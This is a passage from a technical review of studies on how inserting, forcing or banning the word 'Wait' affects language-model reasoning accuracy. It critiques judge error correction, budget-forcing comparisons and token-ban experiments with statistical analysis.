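true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction's denominator is 0.268 + 0.939 − 1 = 0.207. The revision rate after "Wait," at the last RL-Zero checkpoint becomes (0.208 − 0.061) / 0.207, or 71%, and the rate after "Next," becomes slightly negative. The difference between them grows from 15 points to 74. For Qwen2.5-32B, the same correction increases the difference from 36 points to 175, which is impossible because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. So either the audit badly misestimated the judge's error rates, or those rates vary across models and inserted words.

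*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyzes this danger. A small denominator magnifies any mismatch in the assumed error rates, in this case nearly fivefold. If the judge is more accurate on one side of a comparison than the other, the corrected difference can have the wrong sign.

The published rates are also compatible with "Wait," having no effect on revision. Suppose that 5% of continuations truly revise the step after either word, and that the judge catches 26.8% of those. It would then report the observed 5.5% after "Next," if it wrongly flagged 4.4% of the remaining continuations, and the observed 20.8% after "Wait," if it wrongly flagged 20.5% of them. That could happen if "Wait," prompts the model to sound doubtful and then confirm the step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) includes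 an example in which a model responds to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explains why. A weak judge could easily mistake this for a revision.

Still, the judge's errors alone can't explain the gap. The judge wasn't shown the inserted word, so it would have flagged the continuations after "Wait," and "Next," equally often if they had been alike. The cue therefore changes what the model writes next, but it's unclear whether the change is a revision, a quick check or just a shift in tone.

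Some further evidence supports a real effect. A second judge from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, agreed better with the panel (kappa 0.43). It also found more revision after "Wait," though by only 6.2 points at the last RL-Zero checkpoint. Kou and colleagues repeated the test on new partial traces from the base model. The effect rose over training from 12.0 to 26.3 points with the original judge and from 5.0 to 12.8 with the second. Both judges found an effect in the same direction, but the original judge's estimates were at least twice as large.

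### The check that needed no judge

Kou and colleagues had foreseen trouble with judges and registered another outcome, which a program could compute by fixed rules. It looked for continuations that restated the quantity from the last step with a different value. On this measure "Wait," had no detectable effect. At the last RL-Zero checkpoint it produced 1.2 points fewer changed values than "Next,", with an interval from −4.5 to 2.0. In Qwen2.5-32B, where the judge had found a 36-point effect, the program flagged 3.8% of continuations after either word. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly different RL-Zero figures, 15.8 points for the judged effect and −2.3 for this one.)

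The program's null result is not evidence that "Wait," only makes models sound as if they are revising, because the program was poor at detecting changed values when tested. A larger language model confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes, a precision of 10%. The program also flagged none of 19 continuations in which the larger model did identify a changed value. It could use only partial traces whose last step contained a readable equation, which excluded 172 of the 300.

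The judge also recorded whether a revision replaced the correct value with a wrong one. In RL-Zero, this rate was between 0.2% and 0.4% after "Wait,". Kou and colleagues describe it as a share of revisions, but the base model's 1,200 continuations contained only about 140 revisions, so a single harmful one would have been 0.7%. The rate is more likely a share of all continuations, which would make 1% to 3% of the judged revisions harmful. If that is roughly right, most revisions reworked a correct step and reached the same value again, which looks more like checking than blind obedience. This estimate also depends on a judge that misses most revisions.

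### A trend that ran backward

A separate audit shows that a judge with fairly good agreement can still give the wrong answer. Kou and colleagues asked how often models revise in traces with nothing inserted, before and after reinforcement learning. The panel labeled 60 sentences from the RL-Zero base model and a late checkpoint, and the researchers weighted the results to reflect the full traces.

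| Labels from | Base model | Late checkpoint | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

*Share of sentences labeled as revisions.*

Revisions became more common according to the human labels but halved according to the first judge's. The two judges have similar kappas, but kappa averages over both checkpoints, and the first judge labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. The human figures are imprecise, with an interval from 4.4% to 36.0% at the late checkpoint.

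This kind of error matters for the insertion test because the same judge produced its main results. The claim that the effect of "Wait," grew during training is vulnerable because it compares checkpoints. The comparison between "Wait," and "Next," at a single checkpoint is safer, since a judge that generally reports too many revisions would raise both rates.

### Do right answers turn wrong?

Software can grade final answers, which avoids the problem of judging revisions. Von Recum and colleagues took traces that had led to correct answers and interfered with them at five points. In one condition, a different model wrote a correct next step, and the original model then continued either directly or after an added "Wait". On 326 logic problems, the researchers measured how often at least five of eight continuations ended in the right answer. Adding "Wait" changed this rate by between −0.04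 and +0.57 percentage points, averaged over models.

The cue did almost no harm when the reasoning was on course for a right answer. It raised the share of correct answers by 7 to 21 points when the trace had drifted to an unrelated topic, which suggests that models respond to what is in the trace as well as to the cue. After a wrong step, it added less than a point because the models usually recovered without it. The study kept only problems that every model had solved, which made correct answers easier to reach, and it had no neutral word for comparison.

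Von Recum and colleagues also found that models produced more expressions of doubt than usual after any insertion, even a correct step in another model's style. The doubt faded within about five sentences. Their automated classifier for doubt agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.87 on a balanced set of doubtful and ordinary sentences. Doubt may be easier to recognize than revision, which requires a reader to work out whether anything changed.

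Other studies add the cue after a complete solution, on harder problems. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added "Wait" or "Alternatively" up to 40 times on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reasoning model QwQ and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Three stronger models did the reverse. Every model corrected less than 10% of its wrong answers.

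In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept 98.9% of its AIME answers after one "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B kept only 70% of its answers, but its accuracy rose only from 15.6% to 16.7%. Many of its changes must therefore have been corrections offset by new errors, or have replaced one wrong answer with another.

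Neither study compared the cue with a neutral word, so the models may have lost some right answers just because they kept reasoning. Models also abandon correct answers when no cue is inserted. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 such cases, in which a model's answer went from right to wrong as its token limit increased. In 54 of them, the model explicitly rejected the correct answer. In one of these, the model wrote "Wait, I should double-check" on its own and then replaced the correct answer, 220, with 198.

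### What a conclusive test needs

A better test would use two versions of each partial trace, one ending in a correct step and the other in the same step with an error. It would then add "Wait," "Next," or nothing to each version. Kou and colleagues built such pairs, but only for a different experiment, on when models write a marker themselves. Arithmetic steps would let software confirm which version is correct, and a second neutral word would show whether the result depends on "Next," in particular. The test should record separately whether the model names an error, whether it revises the step, and whether it answers correctly.

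The test most needs more human labels, spread over every inserted word and every checkpoint. A better judge would help, but correcting for the existing judge's errors is impractical. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the 71% figure to within five points that way would take more than 7,000 human-labeled examples, split evenly between revisions and non-revisions. People could reach the same precision by labeling about 320 continuations directly.

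Testing only whether the cue has an effect takes even less work. If the true revision rates were 20% after "Wait," and 5% after "Next,", about 75 hand-labeled continuations of each, from different partial traces, would detect the difference 80% of the time. Testing whether the cue has a larger effect after faulty steps than after correct ones requires more continuations, because it involves four rates instead of two. About 250 continuations per condition, or 1,000 in all, would be enough to detect a 15-point gap between the two effects.

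## Adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop

In budget forcing, the cue comes after the model has finished a solution instead of partway through one. Muennighoff and colleagues developed the technique for s1-32B, a model they made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Each time the model tries to end its reasoning, the software replaces the stop signal with "Wait" and the model continues from there. After a set number of replacements, the software lets the model stop reasoning and write its final answer.

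Budget forcing can also shorten reasoning. If the trace reaches a maximum length, the software inserts the stop signal, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

The accuracy of s1-32B on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7% with four added "Wait" cues. Accuracy leveled off at six cues, and blocking the stop signal too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The published curve of accuracy against reasoning length rises by much more than 6.7 points, but *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* attributes most or all of that rise to the limit on reasoning length. The curve is therefore weak evidence about "Wait", because it mainly shows that cutting a model's reasoning short makes it less accurate.

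### One AIME problem

Muennighoff and colleagues compared words by blocking the stop signal twice on each problem and varying what they added in its place. They used AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Stop signal | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 57.6% (114) |
| Blocked twice, no word added | 50.0% (15) | 90.2% (451) | 55.1% (109) |
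| Replaced twice by "Alternatively" | 50.0% (15) | 92.2% (461) | 59.6% (118) |
| Replaced twice by "Hmm" | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) |
| Replaced twice by "Wait" | 53.3% (16) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) |

*Accuracy, with the number of problems solved in parentheses.*

Adding "Wait" led to one more correct answer on AIME 2024 than adding "Hmm", and the two had equal scores on the other two tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

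A difference of one problem can't show that one word is better than another. If two words work equally well and the model solves a problem with only one of them, that word is equally likely to be either one. The chance that n such problems are all solved with the same word is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 100% for one problem, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. For the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold, the model would have had to solve six problems with "Wait" that it missed with "Hmm" and miss none that it solved with "Hmm", which is a 20-point difference on AIME.

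Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval of −13.3 to +20.0 points for another 3.3-point gap on AIME, between models trained on different data. They also warn that scores can change when they rerun the same model with the same random seed, because small numerical differences, for example from a different batch size, sometimes alter one token and then everything after it.

The difference between adding a word and adding none is larger. "Wait" solved 14 more MATH-500 problems and nine more GPQA questions than blocking the stop signal alone. The MATH-500 gap would pass the same test if the results of the two conditions differed on about 40 problems or fewer, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't give that number. However, "Wait" only brought the MATH-500 score back to what it was without any intervention, so on those problems it seems only to have offset the harm from blocking the stop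 signal.

Blocking the signal and adding nothing isn't a neutral condition either, because it forces the model to replace its preferred next token with one it had given a lower probability.

A week after releasing s1-32B, the researchers trained a second version, s1.1, on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" once or twice did not change its AIME scores, which stayed at 56.7% for 2024 and 50.0% for 2025. Its MATH-500 score rose by one point and its GPQA score by up to three.

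### What the cue changes at the stop signal

Replacing the stop signal with "Wait" simultaneously hints that the model made an error, adds tokens, and gives the model another chance to answer, so each of these factors needs its own control.

| Possible cause of a gain | Control | Expected result if this is the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| The word's meaning | Replace the stop signal with a neutral word such as "Next," | The gain disappears |
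| The extra tokens | Add the same number of reasoning tokens without the cue | The gain remains |
| The extra chance to answer | Have the model answer again, or start afresh, without the cue | The gain remains |

The causes can also work together. For example, a word might matter only because it leads the model to write more, in which case changing the word would also change the length of the response.

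### Which words work

In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) used far more data to compare words. They tested three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, drawing 64 samples per AIME problem, 16 per MATH-500 problem and six per GSM8K-Platinum problem. The software replaced the stop signal up to three times.

| Model and test | No cue | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Instruction to critique | Learned token |
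|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K-Platinum | 78.1% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K-Platinum | 88.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K-Platinum | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
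| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 79.6% | 81.9% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% |

*Accuracy. All standard errors are below 0.7 points.*

"Wait" and "Hmm" were again within a point of each other, and both did better than "Alternatively". "Critique your previous step and try again" is the most explicit request for reflection, but it raised accuracy by less than a point at best and lowered it by two at worst. All five insertions gave the models the same number of extra chances to answer, so the extra chances alone can't explain the differences in accuracy. The extra tokens still could, because the researchers did not hold length constant.

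On AIME 2024, adding "Wait" raised scores by 0.1 to 2.7 points, less than one problem is worth. An effect this small would have been undetectable in the original comparison, which ran each condition once.

The last column shows the result of replacing "Wait" with a token that Ringel and colleagues trained for the purpose. They froze the model and adjusted only the token's embedding, the vector that represents it. They started with a copy of the embedding for "Wait" and used reinforcement learning to reward correct, properly formatted answers. The new token has no dictionary meaning, but the text after it often questions the previous steps. In one problem about selling eggs, the model had arrived at $7,938 a week. After the token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294.

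The learned token also led to longer traces. Ringel and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the whole gain, because accuracy was higher even among responses of similar length. But the token itself affects length, so comparing responses of similar length can introduce selection bias.

Their study also shows that the scoring method can reverse the measured effect of "Wait". With a program that only accepted answers in the required box, "Wait" appeared to lower the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K-Platinum from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a language model also checked the answers that the program couldn't read, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The cue had made the model box its answers less often, so the program rejected more correct answers when "Wait" was added.

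### When there is nothing to reconsider

Phrases that don't hint at an error can work much better than "Wait" if the model has barely started. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) studied models that often stopped without answering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing for 58% of the GSM8K problems it got wrong. Their method inserts a phrase the first time the token that ends the response is among the k most likely next tokens, with k set to 2 for Llama. It can therefore intervene slightly before the model would have stopped.

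On MultiArith, accuracy was 15.6% with no insertion and 21.1% with "Wait". It was 50.6% with "Well", 49.4% with either "So" or "Because", and 33.3% with "I might be wrong." Inserting "Keep reasoning." lowered accuracy to 12.2%.

"So" and "Because" introduce more reasoning without casting doubt, which suits a model that hasn't produced an answer yet. Extra length can't explain the gain, since responses averaged 183 tokens with "Well" and 195 without it. Jin and colleagues chose "Well" from more than 20 candidates using MultiArith itself, so its score there is probably slightly inflated. "Well" also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 7.0% to 34.6%, but when the prompt already included "Let's think step by step," inserting it lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 34.3%.

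At the other extreme, inserted text can change a finished answer without any further reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted text at 90 points where a small model would have answered correctly. The text began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and then named a specific wrong answer. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time and gave the suggested wrong answer 64.4% of the time. The model had no room to recheck anything, so the text itself caused this effect. However, most of the effect could be due to the suggested answer, which a bare "Wait" doesn't include.

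### Are the extra tokens enough?

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that repeatedly replacing the stop signal with "Wait" first raised accuracy and then lowered it. They tested three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. The other models and tests showed the same pattern. If extra tokens were what helped, accuracy should have kept rising as more were added.

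In one of their examples, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises the house's value by 150%. His profit is $70,000, which the model found without any cue. With a trace of about 5,000 tokens, it wrote "I think I'm making a mistake here", although it had made none, and still answered $70,000. At 12,000 tokens, its answer changed from the correct $70,000 to −$10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by variance. They treat the model's answer as a point drawn from a normal distribution, and the reward as a bell curve centered on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centers and S is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

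E[reward] = (1 / √(2πS)) × exp(−d² / 2S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at S = d². When the model's typical answer is far from the best one, increasing the spread at first puts more answers near the best one, but past the peak it puts more of them far away. On this account, "Wait" raises accuracy by making answers more random, and the early gain is an "illusion" of better reasoning.

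The model explains the shape of the curve, but it fits math problems poorly. A math answer is usually either right or wrong, and a numerically close answer counts as wrong, so accuracy is the probability of the right answer. On problems that a language model usually gets right, which include most of GSM8K here, spreading its answers at random would lower accuracy from the start. For accuracy to rise to 87.3%, probability must move toward right answers, as it would if rechecking fixed more answers than it spoiled.

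The measurements of randomness are also hard to interpret. Ghosal and colleagues report that the entropy of the final answers on MATH-500 rose from 0.02 to 3.0 during the experiment, while accuracy at the end was still 78.3%. Even if entropy was measured in bits, a model that accurate would need more than a thousand different wrong answers per problem to reach 3.0. The measure therefore probably includes differences in how the model words its answer.

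Tests on newer models also found little benefit from length alone. In *Budget Internalization*, adding up to four "Wait"s made a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a token cap write about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens when it had plenty of room. Its accuracy did not change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on a coding test. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), researchers appended "Wait" to the responses of a further-trained Qwen3-8B until they reached a fixed length. At 8,000 tokens, this nearly doubled the output and lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 28.5%. At 16,000, it added 11,275 tokens and raised accuracy by half a point.

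These are small open models. How much extra reasoning helps also depends on the difficulty of the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* finds that accuracy on the easiest competition problems peaked at around 1,500 tokens, while the hardest ones benefited from up to about 8,000. An average over all problems can therefore hide a gain on hard problems and a loss on easy ones.

Some continued reasoning is useful even without a cue. *VERS* (2026) compares three ways to proceed once a model has given the same answer four times in a row, usually after about 540 tokens. When the model continued as normal, it used another 2,388 tokens and reached 53.2% accuracy. When it had to stop reasoning and write up an answer, accuracy was 49.4%. When the researchers steered its internal activations to make it finish sooner, it reached 53.0% with only 588 more tokens. Most of the extra tokens in normal reasoning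 therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

### Another chance to answer

The same experiment shows that a new chance to answer can raise scores by itself. Returning the settled answer as it stood scored 13.7 points lower than normal reasoning, but having the model write up an answer scored only 3.9 points lower. Writing the final response therefore recovered about 10 points, with no cue and no further reasoning in the trace.

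The effect is larger when a model has not answered at all. *Budget Internalization* reports that Qwen3.5-4B reached a 4,000-token limit on 96% of GPQA questions before it was trained with that limit. Ending the reasoning at the limit and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points, so the model had often done enough work to answer by then.

An interruption can also get a model out of a loop in which it repeats the same text. In *SkillFactory* (2025), models reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens, received a phrase or tag prompting another attempt, and could then continue to 8,192. A model trained only by reinforcement learning gained 6.9 points on multiplication and 1.2 on Countdown, a number puzzle. The SkillFactory model, which had been trained to retry, gained 1.3 points on multiplication and 5.3 on Countdown. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to breaking these loops.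 Almost any inserted text might have that effect, regardless of its meaning.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of the extra chance directly by using the same number of tokens for independent attempts. They sampled several fresh traces and took the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, this raised their smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, while repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points.

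The comparison is a strong argument against using extra tokens on repeated cues, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra chance to answer. Voting can discard an occasional bad answer, whereas budget forcing keeps only the last answer, even if earlier ones were better. A fairer test would also take a vote among the answers the model would have given before and after each "Wait". *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes another useful design, which compares one call of 6,000 reasoning tokens with three calls of 2,000.

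Muennighoff and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about voting, because votes among up to 64 answers did not match s1-32B. But those answers came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that was trained on reasoning traces to produce s1-32B, so the comparison mixes the effect of that training with the effect of budget forcing.

### Answers already within reach

Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop gives it both a cue and an extra chance to reason. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by inserting cues partway through incorrect reasoning traces, where the model was going to continue anyway. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with up to 14 billion parameters on competition math and on GPQA questions without the answer choices.

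They call the share of continuations that end in the right answer the value of a partial trace, and compare it with and without each insertion. Each value comes from eight continuations. The insertions were of three kinds:

- a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a hint about the problem, written by a stronger model, that didn't reveal the answer
- a hint written for an unrelated problem

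The unrelated hint controls for the effect of inserting text. The researchers looked in particular at partial traces from which all eight unaided continuations had failed. On these traces, the unrelated hint helped very little, the prompts to reflect helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped much more. The control matters here because the measured success rate starts at zero and can't fall, so any insertion will look slightly helpful if a few of its continuations succeed by luck.

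Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already reach, and rarely leads to new ones. Their evidence also includes reflective words that models write themselves. Compared with continuations in which the software banned such words, these words helped mainly where some continuations were already succeeding, and they made the final answers less varied. Ghosal and colleagues report the opposite effect on variety for repeated forced cues. The two results are compatible, since one well-placed "wait" could help a model settle on an answer while a long series of forced ones makes its answers less consistent. Lee and colleagues also count distinct answers, so differences in wording are less likely to distort their measure.

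Whether a problem is "within reach" depends on how many attempts the model gets. The researchers took 76 partial traces that had no success in eight continuations and sampled up to 64 continuations of each. This produced at least one success for 28 of them. On those 28, prompts to reflect still helped only a little, while relevant hints helped substantially. This suggests that a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts needs more than a reminder to check its work.

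This pattern fits more than one explanation of budget forcing. If "Wait" only made the model try again, regardless of the word's meaning, the model would still succeed mostly on problems it can sometimes solve. The prompts to reflect are also more explicit than "Wait" alone. The unrelated hint differs from those prompts in length and content as well as meaning, and "Next," would be a closer control for "Wait".

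Lee and colleagues also tried budget forcing itself on a small model they had trained to ask a stronger one for help, at points where it was about to ask. Letting it ask raised the value by 5.3 percentage points on average, while making it reason for up to 512 more tokens added essentially nothing. Training had rewarded the model for asking only when doing so was worthwhile, so more reasoning was unlikely to help at these points.

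## Removing the word from reasoning

Inserting "Wait" tests the effect of adding the word, but reasoning models also write it often on their own. To find out whether their reasoning depends on it, researchers prevent the models from writing it.

### How a ban works

Before each new token, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

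p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The software bans a token by setting its score to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the token's probability becomes zero. If the banned tokens had a combined probability of b, every other token's probability is multiplied by 1 / (1 − b).

A ban therefore has little effect except where the model was likely to write the word. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that "wait" had an average probability of 0.88 at the points where a reasoning model wrote it. Banning a word with that probability makes each alternative about eight times as likely.

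Some studies instead subtract a fixed penalty from the word's score, which makes the word rarer without ruling it out. A penalty of λ divides the word's odds by e^λ. *PathCal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty of 5, which on its own would cut a probability of 88% to about 5%.

If a model stays as accurate when "Wait" is banned, it did not need the word to reach that accuracy. This result doesn't show whether inserting the word into a faulty trace would lead to a correction. It still could, because a model can fix the same error with "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36" or with "Three boxes hold 36 pens". A drop in accuracy wouldn't show that insertion helps either, since awkward replacement text might have caused the drop. A ban also applies to the whole trace, so the two versions can differ everywhere after the first blocked "Wait".

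### Shorter traces, similar math scores

The best-known ban is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Some of the 17 entries on the final list clearly signal hesitation or checking, such as "wait", "hmm" and "verify", but others are everyday words, including "but", "however", "now", "other" and "any". The software found every token containing one of these entries, and the researchers removed unreasonable matches such as "Ohio" by hand. This filtering matters because "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any".

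The study covered five models and ten benchmarks. It tested three text models on three math competitions and GPQA Diamond, and two models that accept images on four image benchmarks. One of those two was also tested on two video benchmarks. Responses could run to 32,768 tokens, and an unfinished trace counted as wrong.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
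| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16% to 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13% to 16% |

*Accuracy without and with the NoWait ban.*

Accuracy rose in five of these nine comparisons and fell in four, and each change on AIME amounts to about one problem or less. On the image benchmarks, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points, while traces became 21% to 60% shorter. The claim that NoWait doesn't compromise "model utility" is fair for the math tests but generous for the image tests.

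A later rerun found a small but consistent drop in accuracy on text as well. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used NoWait as a baseline for its own method, on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across five math and science tests, NoWait shortened responses by 20% to 26% and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons and was unchanged in the other two. The largest drop was on GPQA, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 60.1% to 55.6%.

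Wang, Feng and colleagues found much bigger losses in smaller Qwen3 models (4 to 14 billion parameters), which lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute this to distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's outputs, because Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning and held up well. But every distilled model in the comparison was also smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could explain the losses equally well.

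### Banning other words instead

Banning any word might disturb a model, so a fair test needs a comparison with bans on other words. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) made this comparison in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They suppressed the markers either by instructing the models to write formally and avoid a list of words, or by banning the same words outright, with their scores set to minus infinity.

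One control banned randomly chosen words. The other banned words that appear about as often as the markers do.

| Model and ban | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no ban | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, markers | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 1.5B, random words | 25.7% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 74.6% |
| 1.5B, frequency-matched words | 27.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 74.4% |
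| 7B, no ban | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, markers | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| 7B, random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| 7B, frequency-matched words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

*Accuracy of single responses, averaged over five runs. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields.*

Banning the markers gave better scores in every column than banning either type of control word. Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers have a specific role in organizing reflection. A simpler reading is that the markers are easier to do without than the control words. A model solving a word problem can drop "hmm" much more easily than "total", which is on the random list along with "first", "value" and "result". The frequency-matched lists include "that", "from" and "which".

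On BIG-Bench Hard, the frequency-matched ban also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score, by 1.2 points compared with 2.3 for the marker ban. About half of the gain therefore didn't require banning markers.

The list of banned markers is broad. Besides "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", it includes "I", "we", "let", "consider", "using", "case" and "like", though it omits "but" and "however". A model that can't write "we" or "let" has to change the style of nearly every step, so it is unknown how much of any change in accuracy came from banning "wait".

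Instructing a model to avoid "wait" is an even weaker test of the word's effect, because the instruction often failed to remove it. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction could even make the word more frequent. The request for formal language may also have changed much more than the markers. It raised the smaller model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 28.0% to 33.1% and lowered the larger model's score on MMLU-Pro from 38.7% to 32.7%.

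### Better reasoning, or just finishing in time?

Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. An unfinished response usually has no final answer to grade, so accuracy is roughly

accuracy = P(finished) × P(correct | finished)

A ban that shortens traces can increase the share of responses a model finishes while lowering the accuracy of those responses. Suppose a model finishes 75% of its responses and gets 80% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If it finishes 85% with the ban and gets 75% of those right, overall accuracy rises to about 64%.

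The limit was low enough to matter on AIME. Jiang and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its responses to AIME 2024 averaged 5,678 tokens. For the average to be that high, at least 39% of the responses must have been longer than 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K the average was only 339 tokens, so the limit should rarely have cut off a response. GSM8K is also where banning the markers lowered both models' accuracy, by 3.0 and 1.7 points.

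The MMLU-Pro scores also suggest that truncation affected the results. With no ban, the smaller model scored 7.7%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so many of its responses can't have contained a readable answer. But truncation doesn't explain everything, because the marker ban lowered the smaller model's score on AIME, where shorter traces should have helped most.

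Yu and colleagues also report pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k attempts. On AIME, the ban raised the larger model's pass@16 from 48.1% to 58.8%, which they take as a sign that correct solutions became easier to reach. Truncation affects this measure too, since one finished attempt can be enough to solve a problem. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also raise its pass@k just by answering less consistently, because sixteen random guesses between two options will almost always include the right one.

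NoWait is less vulnerable to this problem. Its token limit was about twice the longest average response in the math tests, and accuracy there stayed roughly the same under the ban. In the rerun by Xiang and colleagues, any effect of the limit of about 16,000 tokens would have favored the shorter traces, but accuracy still fell.

Reporting the share of unfinished responses under each condition would do much to settle the question. Raising the limit until nearly every response finishes would be better still.

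### Checking without the markers

Models still check their work when they can't write the words that usually introduce a check. In one NoWait example, Qwen3-32B solved an algebra problem, discarded a root that didn't fit and verified its answer in both original equations. Without the ban on those words, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again."

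A model can even reflect explicitly on its answer and revise it without the markers. On a GSM8K problem about apples, a model that Yu and colleagues had banned from using them wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding." It then reread the problem, rejected its answer of 170 because it had left out the sister's apples, and changed it to 350.

To measure how common this is, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify responses by whether they included any checking or reconsidering, either during the solution or after it. On GSM8K, the ban removed the words, but almost none of the larger model's responses went from reflection to no reflection. Many did under the instruction, even though it often left the words in place.

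These labels cover more than explicit reflection, since recalculating a sum or trying a second method counts even if the text never says that anything was wrong. Under the judge's instructions, incomplete responses also count as "no reflection". On harder tests, where long traces hit the limit, this could hide reflection in the unsuppressed responses and make the ban look more harmless than it was.

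Kou and colleagues found that models that hardly write "wait" can also become much more accurate through reinforcement learning. But these models may have other ways of checking their work, whereas a ban removes the word from a model that has learned to use it.

### When a ban does harm

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion to NoWait. At each step of a trace, they estimated how much information the model's internal state shared with the correct answer. A step counted as a peak if its value exceeded

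Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

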